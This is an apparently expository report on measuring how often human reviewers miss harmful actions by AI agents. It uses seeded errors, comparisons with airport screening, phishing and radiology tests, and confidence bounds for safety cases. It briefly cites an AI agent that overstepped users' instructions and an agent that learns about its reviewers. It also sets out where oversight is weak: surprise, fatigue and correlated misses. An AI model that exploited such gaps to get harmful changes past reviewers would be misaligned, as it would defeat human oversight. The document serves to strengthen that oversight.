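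Tests built from real incidents also leave out errors that nobody noticed. To evaluate the software behind auto mode, Anthropic collected 52 cases in which its agent had overstepped a user's instructions. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The software let 17% of these actions through. Its miss rate could be higher for errors too subtle for people to notice, which are the ones a company most needs it to catch.

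Records can still refute an oversight claim. If reviewers stopped 30 harmful actions and the company later found 10 others they had missed, the miss rate was at least 25%, because any undiscovered misses would raise it. That would disprove a claim that reviewers miss no more than 5%. But if the company found no misses, the reviewers may have caught everything, or nobody may have found what they missed. To tell which, the company has to know about some of the errors in advance, as it would with seeded errors.

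## How can reviewers be tested without warning them?

A company that tests its reviewers by planting errors in an AI agent's work has to keep the reviewers from expecting them. Airports and employers have tested people during normal work for years, but have not always managed to keep the tests secret. Other fields have had to rely on tests that people recognise as tests, and have learned how misleading the results can be.

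### False threats on airport X-ray screens

Bombs and guns hardly ever turn up in passengers' bags, so many airports use software that adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real bag. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns at once whether the software added it. If it didn't, staff inspect the bag. Airports use the system, called threat image projection, to keep screeners alert and to score them.

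*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million false threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. It compared screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who found more false threats also did better in the covert tests. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the false threats. A screener who finds 90% of false threats will therefore probably find fewer than 90% of real ones.

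One reason may be that some false threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images. They judged that about a third contained visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray, but 8% when the software had placed it in a bag. A screener who learns to spot such flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

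Familiarity with the images may also raise the scores. The airport in the 2025 study used two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. Screeners' scores rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images.

The false threats were not very surprising either, because screeners knew that the software was scoring them and a false threat appeared in about one bag in 35. Covert tests were much rarer, at about 2.5 per screener over the four years. Surprise could therefore explain some of the gap between the two scores, but the items also differed, so the study cannot separate the causes.

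Difficulty had a large effect on the results of the covert tests. According to the study's statistical model, an average screener at one of the checkpoints would find a gun about 82% of the time in the simplest kind of test, 61% in a harder kind and 35% in the hardest. A company that seeds errors could likewise lower or raise the miss rate by choosing easier or harder errors.

### Covert tests of American checkpoints

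In 2015, ABC News reported that screeners at US airports had failed 67 of 70 covert tests in which testers tried to carry potential weapons through checkpoints. The figure came from officials who had heard the results of an inspector general's report. The official results are secret. In *TSA* (Roth, 2015), a statement to Congress, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security called that year's results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across eight airports.

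Roth explains that the tests covered the whole checkpoint, and that the 67 failures included faults in equipment and procedures as well as human error. The 96% failure rate therefore doesn't measure how often screeners overlooked weapons they could have seen. If a scanner doesn't show an object, the person watching the screen can't notice it. But in one test that ABC News describes, screeners searched the tester by hand after an alarm went off and still missed a fake explosive taped to his back.

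A test of the whole review process shows whether harmful actions would get through, but not why. If reviewers approve harmful actions, the company also needs to know whether the approval screen showed them the relevant details. Otherwise it may retrain the reviewers when it should fix the software.

Covert tests also need good records. In 2016, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees airport checkpoints, had judged the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes unreliable. Some airports also did not report results from tests of whether screeners could identify prohibited items.

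### Simulated phishing emails

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages that criminals use to steal passwords or install harmful software. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees of a large Californian health organisation. About once a month, each employee received one of ten fake emails. Anyone who clicked on its link failed the test. The organisation randomly assigned employees to receive one of four kinds of training after a failure, or to a control group that saw only an ordinary error page.

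Training reduced the failure rate by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email had a much larger effect. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. Without the control group, a switch to easier emails could have looked like a benefit of training.

Employees knew that the organisation ran such tests, but not when, and 56% still clicked at least once during the trial. The notice may have made them more careful, but the trial couldn't measure this effect because everyone received it. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which emails that warned of consequences for future failures worked as well as training. This suggests that much of the benefit of training comes from reminding people of the threat.

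An employee can pass a phishing test by recognising the trick or by never opening the email, so not clicking is weak evidence of detection. A company that tests reviewers should therefore record whether they noticed the error as well as whether they stopped it.

### The same radiologists at work and in a test

People can perform worse on a test they know about than in their normal work. In *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. The researchers compared the radiologists' decisions to recall women for more tests with the original decisions in the clinic. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic, and their performance there varied less from one person to another.

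This seems to conflict with the experiment by Evans and colleagues, in which radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in a laboratory. One possible explanation is that readers in some earlier studies had computer aids or extra images only in the clinic, as Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography*. They gave ten expert readers 200 mammograms each from the readers' own past work. The new judgements matched the original reports about equally well in a laboratory and in the readers' usual workplace. The match was worse for readers who could not see the women's earlier mammograms, so missing information seems to have mattered more than an unfamiliar room.

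Soh and colleagues also saw signs that readers found more cancers in the tests than they had at work. However, they had deliberately made up to half of the cancers in the set ones that the reader had missed the first time. A reader who looks at these again will find some by chance, so this is weak evidence that being tested made readers more alert.

The contents of a test also affect whether it distinguishes strong reviewers from weak ones. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance*, gave 83 radiologists sets of about 109 mammograms and told them that cancer would be more common than usual. The correlation between how much cancer radiologists detected in the test and at work was 0.46 when a set contained 15 cancers that were hard to see, but close to zero when it contained 30 cancers.

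*Imaging Technology and Practice Assessments*, a commentary from Gur's research group, concludes that radiologists may behave differently in a laboratory in ways that nobody can predict. If so, a developer can't correct a laboratory miss rate by always adjusting it in the same direction, and has to measure reviewers at work instead.

### Nuclear crews who expect an accident

Nobody can safely plant a serious fault in a working reactor, so control-room crews practise on simulators. The crews don't know which fault is coming, but they know something will go wrong. A simulator can therefore show how well a crew diagnoses a fault and follows procedures, but it is a poor guide to how long the crew would take to suspect one during a routine shift.

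Specialists in human reliability analysis, who estimate how often operators will fail, adjust for such differences mostly by judgement. A common approach is to multiply a standard probability of failure by factors for the conditions. In SPAR-H, a method published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2005, the standard probability of a wrong diagnosis is 1 in 100. High stress doubles it and extreme stress multiplies it by five. The method's eight factors also include available time, training and the quality of procedures, but not surprise. An analyst who wants to allow for surprise must use another factor, such as stress.

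Such adjustments are hard to check. *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues) reviewed 17 attempts to model pilot error, some of which used human reliability analysis. Only nine included data that could even partly test the model, and none included a true quantitative test. An AI developer has an advantage over a nuclear operator because it can safely place an error in ordinary work, as long as it makes sure the error never takes effect. It can then measure how surprise affects reviewers instead of guessing at a multiplier.

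### A test for engineers who review an agent's code

Suppose 60 engineers at a company each review about 20 code changes a day from an AI agent. The company's safety case claims that the engineers will stop dangerous changes, and the company wants to know how often they would miss one they had no reason to expect.

The company should start by writing down the type of error and the setting. Here the error is a change that removes a permission check, so that one customer could read another's records. The setting is ordinary review by one engineer, after the change has passed the automatic tests. If the company normally requires two engineers to approve a change, it should test pairs, because the safety case depends on what the pair lets through.

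The participants should be the engineers who do this work every day, with their usual tools, deadlines and number of changes to review. Volunteers might be more careful than their colleagues, and setting aside a quiet afternoon for the test would give participants time they normally lack.

The company then prepares several versions of the error for different parts of the software. It can have the agent write them, so that the code and its explanation look like the agent's usual work. Engineers outside the test can check this by trying to pick out the seeded change from a set of ten without examining what the code does. If they succeed much more than a tenth of the time, something other than the error itself reveals it.

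Each reviewer should see a realistic run of correct changes before the error appears. Someone who reviews 20 changes a day will see about 400 in a month of work. Experienced reviewers may have seen thousands already, so the company may only need to check its records. It should note how many changes each person has reviewed and when they last met a serious error. If someone has just caught a real one, the company should delay their test.

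On the day of the test, the company randomly divides the engineers into two groups of 30. As one group starts work, the company sends them a message saying that one of their next 20 changes contains a serious planted error. The other group gets no message. Every engineer then reviews 20 changes, with one planted error at a random place among them. Because the two groups otherwise do the same work, any difference in their miss rates beyond chance comes from the warning.

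If a reviewer approves the seeded change, the software should appear to accept it but keep it out of the product. The company can block the change both in the system that merges code and in the system that releases it to customers, and should test both blocks beforehand with a harmless change. It should also keep the seeded code away from other engineers and from the agent, which might otherwise build on it. Someone who knows about the test has to be on call in case a reviewer reports the error and the security team starts treating it as a real emergency.

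The company should decide in advance how to score each response.

| What the reviewer does | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Identifies the missing permission check and blocks the change | Caught |
| Mentions the missing check but approves the change | Noticed but not stopped |
| Blocks the change for an unrelated reason | Stopped but not noticed |
| Approves the change without mentioning the missing check | Missed |
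| Does not review the change that day | No result, reported separately |

The company should also record which files the reviewer opened, how long they took to raise the problem and what they did next, such as questioning the agent or alerting a colleague. It needs to count the correct changes that each group blocks as well.

After the test, an interviewer asks each reviewer whether anything seemed unusual and whether they had heard about a test. The interviewer then reveals the error, explains why the company hid it and confirms that it never reached customers. The questions come first because reviewers who already know about the error may believe they suspected it all along.

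### What the results could show

Suppose the test produced these results:

| | No warning | Forewarned |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors missed | 12 of 30 (40%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Correct changes blocked | 6 of 570 (1%) | 23 of 570 (4%) |

A company that had tested only forewarned reviewers would have put a miss rate of 10% in its safety case, when the rate for unexpected errors was 40%. (How sure it could be of either figure with 30 people is a separate question.)

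The false alarms help explain the gap. According to signal detection theory, if the warning had only made reviewers more willing to object, the miss rate would have fallen from 40% to about 20% as false alarms rose from 1% to 4%. A fall to 10% would suggest that the forewarned reviewers also searched more thoroughly. The company might then improve reviews more by helping reviewers search, for instance by highlighting changes to permission checks, than by urging them to be suspicious.

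The company can use later seeded errors to measure how long the experience of a first failure keeps people alert. After the interviews, it could randomly assign 20 of the engineers to get a second error after a week, 20 after a month and 20 after three months. Each engineer should get only one error in this period, because someone who got all three would have had more practice as well as a longer wait before the last one, and the company couldn't separate the two effects.

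If the miss rate rose from 10% after a week to 35% after three months, the benefit of a first failure would be wearing off, and the company would have a reason to repeat the exercise. With more engineers, it could also plant a different kind of error, such as code that charges a customer twice, to see whether the benefit is as narrow as it was in the life-support simulation.

### Objections to seeded errors

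Seeding makes errors more common, which could make reviewers better at catching them. Only the first seeded error avoids this effect, because until it appears, an unwarned reviewer has seen errors only at their natural rate. If 1 change in 10,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who handles 20 changes a day will meet a dangerous one about once every two years. One seeded error every three months would make errors nearly nine times as common. They would still be far rarer than false threats on the airport screens, but the results after the first would apply only to a company that keeps seeding at that rate. A company that plans to do so permanently can reasonably include the practice in its safety case.

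Permanent seeding brings another risk, which Buser and colleagues raise for airports. Screeners who only ever see projected threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no projected threat. A reviewer who reports a problem and learns that it isn't a test could make the same mistake. The company should therefore treat every report as real until someone has checked the code.

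News of a test can also spread. In April 2006, a TSA official received an email titled "TEST WARNING" about possible tests of airport security. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009), he thought it indicated unauthorised testing by outsiders and asked for permission to pass it on. A warning then went out to staff. The inspector general concluded that the warning had compromised covert testing, although TSA had claimed otherwise, according to Nextgov's *Report concludes internal e-mail compromised airport security test* (2009).

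A company can reduce the chance of a leak by telling very few people, testing everyone on the same day and using different versions of the error. Managers also need a private way to ask whether something suspicious is a test, so that they don't have to warn the whole staff. The forewarned group is a particular risk because its members may sit beside people who don't know about the test. Putting each team entirely in one group would help, but the company would then need more reviewers. If unwarned engineers who reach their seeded change late in the day catch it much more often than those who reach it early, word has probably got out. Some leaks will go unnoticed and will usually make the miss rate look too low.

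A harder objection to answer is that seeded errors may be easier to catch than real ones. The company can base the seeded errors on the agent's past mistakes, have independent engineers rate their difficulty, and report the miss rate for each level. But seeded errors still leave out the kinds that nobody has noticed or thought of. A safety case should therefore limit its claim to the kinds the company tested and treat unfamiliar kinds as an unresolved defeater.

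Reviewers may object to being deceived and watched. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends planting known errors to check overseers, but warns that monitoring them is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. It also warns of Goodhart's law, which says that measures tend to become less useful once people make them targets. Reviewers who fear a bad score might learn to hunt for planted errors and neglect the rest of their work.

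The company can partly answer this objection by telling staff months ahead that it sometimes plants errors, without saying when or what kind. The health organisation in the phishing trial did something similar and also assured employees that their results would not affect their jobs. The company should make the same promise, keep names out of its reports and let people withdraw their results after the interview.

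Promising that managers won't see individual results also deprives them of little information, because one seeded error provides almost no evidence of whether a particular engineer is careful. In the airport study, it took about 100 false threats per screener to tell better from worse screeners even roughly, and more to justify decisions about individuals.

General notice doesn't remove the deception entirely, and it also warns reviewers a little. The warning will probably weaken the longer the company waits between the notice and the first seeded error. Still, reviewers who know that tests happen may miss fewer errors than reviewers who don't, and neither the airport study nor the phishing trial measured that difference. If the company drops the tests after publishing its safety case, the miss rate could rise.

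Finally, a seeded error may escape and cause the damage it was meant to imitate. Suppose each of the two blocks fails once in 1,000 times, and reviewers miss 15 errors, as in the example. If the blocks fail independently, the chance that any of the 15 reaches customers is about 1 in 67,000. If one wrong setting can disable both blocks, the chance could be as high as 1 in 67. The blocks should therefore run on separate systems controlled by different people, and the company should be able to remove the seeded code quickly. For an agent that sends payments or controls machinery, even a small chance of escape may be unacceptable, so its reviewers may have to be tested in a simulator. There, like a nuclear crew, they would know that something was likely to go wrong.

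## How strong a claim can such tests support?

A reviewer can experience a first failure with a system only once, so a test of how people handle it yields one result per person. A company with 60 engineers can collect at most 60 results, however many code changes they review. This limits what the company can claim, even if every engineer handles the failure well.

### What a test without misses supports

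Suppose 20 unwarned reviewers each meet one seeded error and all 20 catch it. The measured detection rate is 100%, but reviewers who catch only 90% of such errors would also have a 12% chance of a perfect score. To find out which rates the test does rule out, let *p* be the true detection rate. If the reviewers work independently, the chance that all *n* of them catch the error is *p* to the power *n*. The 95% lower limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

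*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

If 20 reviewers get a perfect score, the lower limit on the true rate is 86%, because a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time at any lower rate.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a shortcut for the same problem. If a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, and *n* is above 30, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. By this rule, if none of 60 reviewers has a miss, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 5%.

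The number of reviewers a company needs rises steeply with the detection rate it wants to claim, and rises further if any of them misses the error.

| Detection rate to support, with 95% confidence | Reviewers needed if nobody misses | If one misses | If two miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The company should fix the number of reviewers in advance, because adding reviewers until the result looks good enough will lead to overclaiming more than 5% of the time. It should also allow for some misses, because reviewers who catch 97% of errors would get through a 59-person test without a miss only about 17% of the time.

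The limit for a perfect score still holds when people differ in skill. For a given average detection rate, a perfect score is most likely when everyone is equally skilled, so the limit on the average is cautious when skills vary. A leak is more damaging, because one warning can improve many people's results at once.

In the example of the 60 engineers, 12 of 30 missed the error without a warning (95% confidence interval 23% to 59%) and 3 of 30 missed it with one (2% to 27%). The company could be fairly sure that the warning mattered, since chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1.5% of the time. But it could claim only that unwarned engineers catch at least 43% of these errors. Using half the engineers for comparison also limits how strong that claim could be, because a perfect score from 30 unwarned engineers would support a catch rate of at least 90%, compared with 95% if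 all 60 had been unwarned.

Using a cautious 95% limit as a best estimate can mislead. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such limits may backfire in later calculations, and that analysts should instead combine the new result with everything they already know. After 20 catches out of 20, two common starting assumptions meant to be neutral give expected miss rates of 4.5% and 2.4%. If the developer instead gives earlier evidence from pilots the weight of four reviewers, two of whom missed the error, the expected miss rate is 2 in 24, or about 8%. The choice of starting assumption matters most when the test is small, so a safety case should state its assumption and show the result under others.

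### Why more errors per person do not help

If ten reviewers each face 30 errors, only ten of the 300 results are first failures. If all ten reviewers caught their first error, the lower limit on the detection rate for first failures would be 74%. Counting all 300 results, with every error caught, would wrongly put that limit at 99%.

The 290 later results are also worth less than they seem, because someone who overlooks one error is likely to overlook similar ones. A formula from survey sampling, which Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply to panels of auditors, converts correlated results into an equivalent number of independent ones. For *k* results with a correlation of *c* between any two, that number is

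*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*).

If *c* is 0.3, 30 results from one reviewer give about as much information as three independent results, so the ten reviewers' 300 results are equivalent to about 31 independent ones.

In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) compares two versions of software that reviews code. One found planted defects in 22 of 24 runs and the other in 14 of 24, a difference that looked statistically significant (p = 0.017). But the 24 runs were three repetitions of eight cases, and treating each case as one unit raised the p-value to 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Kwon concluded that the experiment needed more cases, not more repetitions. Similarly, a test of first failures needs more people rather than more trials per person.

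Aviation researchers have the same difficulty. In their review of models of pilot error, Wickens and colleagues note that even a well-designed simulation may involve only 8 to 10 pilots. They consider that enough for studying routine performance but too few to show how pilots respond to abnormal events. Even if all ten pilots noticed such an event, that would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%.

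A company could collect more first failures by testing new reviewers as they join, or by pooling results with other companies that use the same agent. A company with 20 new reviewers a year would need three years to reach 59, and by then it would probably be using a different agent. Pooling is faster, but pooled results give an average that may not fit any one company.

### Discounting a result from forewarned reviewers

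Many developers will have tested only reviewers who expected errors. They can still check whether their safety case would hold if surprise affected reviewers as much as it seemed to affect pilots. In the pooled simulator studies, pilots missed 48% of first events and 29% of later ones, so the miss rate was about 66% higher for first events. A developer whose forewarned reviewers missed 10% of errors could apply the same increase and check whether the case holds at a miss rate of 17%. A more cautious developer would start from the upper limit of the test result. If 3 of 30 reviewers missed the error, that limit is 24%, and the same increase raises it to about 40%.

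This sensitivity check shows how much the conclusion depends on an uncertain number. It does not estimate the miss rate for AI review. Code reviewers have more time than the pilots did, and the pooled studies mostly compared different pilots. Nobody had warned the pilots about the later events either, so the gap between surprised and forewarned reviewers could be wider. The ratio also varies widely. It was 1 for events inside the cockpit and about 2.2 for events outside the window. Between the first and second rounds, it was about 1.5 for the programmers who checked an agent's code. It was about 4 for the students in the life-support simulation.

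Even if the pilots' figures applied to reviewers, we could extrapolate the gap to a test with a different miss rate in several ways.

| Method | If 10% missed the error in the test | If 2% missed the error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the miss rate by 1.66 | 17% | 3% |
| Multiply the odds of a miss by 2.26 | 20% | 4% |
| Add 19 percentage points | 29% | 21% |

All three methods turn 29% into 48%, and the pilot data give no reason to prefer one. A developer should try several methods and ratios. If the safety case still holds when 40% of errors escape, the exact effect of surprise matters little. If it fails at 17%, the developer needs an unwarned test or another safeguard.

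Borrowed numbers also tend to stay in use longer than intended. THERP, a method nuclear analysts use to estimate human error, includes standard values for how much one failure raises the chance of another. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that THERP's creators chose those values without a documented basis and recommended updating them. Analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. A developer who uses the pilots' ratio should label it as an assumption and say what evidence would replace it.

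### When two people review the same change

If each of two reviewers misses a share *m* of errors, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*),

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, *r* is 0 and both miss *m*². If they always miss the same errors, *r* is 1 and both miss *m*, so the second reviewer adds nothing. The term *m*(1 − *m*) is the difference between those two extremes, and *r* is the fraction of it that applies.

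| Each reviewer misses | Both miss if *r* = 0 | Both miss if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 23% | 30.5% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.7% |

Correlation between reviewers' misses matters proportionally more when the reviewers are good. Compared with independent misses, a correlation of 0.3 lets through about a third more errors when the miss rate is 48%, and nearly seven times as many when it is 5%.

Shared expectations can produce such a correlation even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose each person misses 75% of dangerous changes during a long run without errors, and 21% soon after the whole team has learned of an error. If half of the dangerous changes arrive in each period, each person misses 48% on average. Two reviewers both miss 56% in the first period and 4% in the second, for an average of 30%, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.3. Identical training, the same approval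 screen and the same persuasive explanation from the agent would have a similar effect. Some errors are also harder to see than others. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a classic experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Nobody has a good value of *r* for people reviewing AI. THERP uses the same formula, with standard values of 5%, 14.3% and 50% for low, moderate and high dependence. When Yang and Park estimated dependence from student operators in a nuclear simulator, their eight results ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate was based on only one or two joint failures, and the failures were successive actions by one person, so they are weak evidence about the dependence between two code reviewers.

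One experiment found almost no correlation between two people's misses. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to find a particular letter in simulated mammograms, a tenth of which contained it. People working alone found 40% of the letters. Pairs found 71% when neither person saw the other's marks, more than the 64% expected from two independent people who each find 40%. But the members of the pairs did somewhat better individually than the people working alone. At their own rates, two independent people would find about 73%, so the observed 71% implies an *r* of roughly 0.07. This is evidence against a large correlation when people search for a known target, but weaker evidence about unexpected failures, because everyone knew what to look for.

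People may also check less when they share the work, as in the chemical plant experiment. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring of an automated system each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. The loss disappeared when people expected feedback on their individual performance. If reviewers who catch 52% of errors alone catch a quarter fewer when paired, each misses 61%. The share of errors that get past both reviewers is 37% if their misses are independent and 44% if *r* is 0.3, compared with 48% for one person working alone. The company should therefore measure *m* among people who know they have a partner.

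Using an AI as the second reviewer does not guarantee independence either. The evidence so far compares AI systems with one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges, making the group equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), ten AI reviewers checked scientific papers containing planted errors, and their detections also had an average correlation of 0.39. A person's errors might overlap less with an AI's, but a company would have to measure that.

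Pairs of reviewers do have one advantage for measurement, because comparing their findings helps estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose two engineers separately review the same code. Each finds 12 real errors that the other missed, and both find another 18. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 12 × 12 / 18 = 8 errors. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) shows that such an estimate is a minimum if the reviewers tend to find the same things. A company could use this method to check ordinary work without planting errors, but mostly for common errors, because dangerous ones may be too rare for two reviewers to find any of the same ones.

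### A claim that a test could refute

"Reviewers will catch harmful changes" is a weak claim because almost any result is compatible with it. The company with 60 engineers could replace it with this one:

"Without advance warning, engineers will block at least 80% of the agent's code changes that remove a permission check (95% confidence), and no more than 3% of correct changes. This claim applies to engineers who each review up to 20 of the agent's changes a day and have encountered a serious or seeded error within the past three months."

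A test of 30 such engineers, each three months after their last error, would support the 80% figure if no more than two missed the new error. The claim would be easier to misuse if any part of it were left out.

| Part of the claim | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Changes that remove a permission check | The company applies the figure to kinds of error it never tested |
| At least 80%, with 95% confidence | Readers cannot tell a result from 30 people from a result from 300 |
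| Up to 20 changes a day | The company doubles the workload and keeps the claim |
| No more than 3% of correct changes blocked | Reviewers reach 80% by rejecting a large share of the agent's work |
| An error within the past three months | Recently alerted reviewers stand in for people who have seen nothing wrong for a year |

The time limit also eases the shortage of first failures. If the company seeds an error for each engineer every three months, it can repeat the test, and it no longer has to make a claim about people who have never encountered an error. The claim would not cover unfamiliar kinds of error, or new employees until they had encountered their first error.

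The company also has to say when the claim lapses. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, the source of the RobotCorp example, ties its claim about code checks to a particular model version, supporting software and set of permissions. After a change to any of these, the agent may propose code but RobotCorp's safety case does not let it merge anything until the checks pass a new test. For claims about reviewers, changes on the human side matter as well. The company should test again if:

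- the agent, its permissions or the approval screen changes
- the workload rises above 20 changes a day
- many of the reviewers are new
- the company stops seeding errors
- two known dangerous changes in a row get past reviewers.

A single miss would not contradict a detection rate of 80%, but at that rate there would be only a 4% chance of two in a row. The claim should also have an expiry date, because an agent can become more capable as it learns about the code and its reviewers, even if nobody updates the agent. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* similarly recommends that a developer justify how long a safety case stays valid and state what AI behaviour would invalidate it.

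### When other safeguards lower the target

A developer may argue, sometimes correctly, that 80% is enough because people are only one layer of protection. In the calculation based on RobotCorp, the code checks together had to stop 97.5% of dangerous changes. If automated checks stop some of the changes that reviewers miss, the reviewers themselves can stop less than 97.5%.

| Share of reviewers' misses that software stops | Detection rate that reviewers need | Reviewers needed for a test without misses |
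|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 119 |
| Half | 95% | 59 |
| 90% | 75% | 11 |

With good enough software, a small team could test a claim that no ordinary company could test otherwise. The first failure also doesn't change how the software responds to later ones, so the company can test it on thousands of different seeded errors.

But the first column covers only the errors that people miss, and software that stops 90% of all dangerous changes may stop far fewer of those. A subtle change might get past both the reviewers and the software because it looks normal. The company should therefore run the software on the seeded errors that reviewers missed, as well as on a general collection. RobotCorp's safety case lists this problem as an open defeater of high severity, since its argument depends on the checks having no shared cause of failure. It also warns that tools the agent helped to build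 may have the same blind spots as the agent.

The order of the layers matters too. If software removes the obvious errors first, reviewers see only the difficult ones, and a miss rate measured on all errors will be lower than their miss rate on the errors they see. If the software only flags changes for a person to judge, it is not a separate layer for errors the person dismisses, because those errors get through despite the flag.

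When the layers are independent, multiplying their 95% limits gives a more cautious result than 95% confidence requires. If reviewers and software each catch 59 of 59 seeded errors, the upper limits on their miss rates are about 5%, and the product is 0.25%. Confidence in that figure is closer to 99% than 95%, because the combined miss rate would exceed it only if both layers were about as bad as their tests allow. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism. This extra caution does not replace evidence of independence. If the two layers always missed the same errors, up to 5% would escape, 20 times the product.

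Reviewers may also check less when they know software will check after them, as some people do when they have a human partner. The company should therefore test its reviewers with the other safeguards running and visible to them, as they would normally be.
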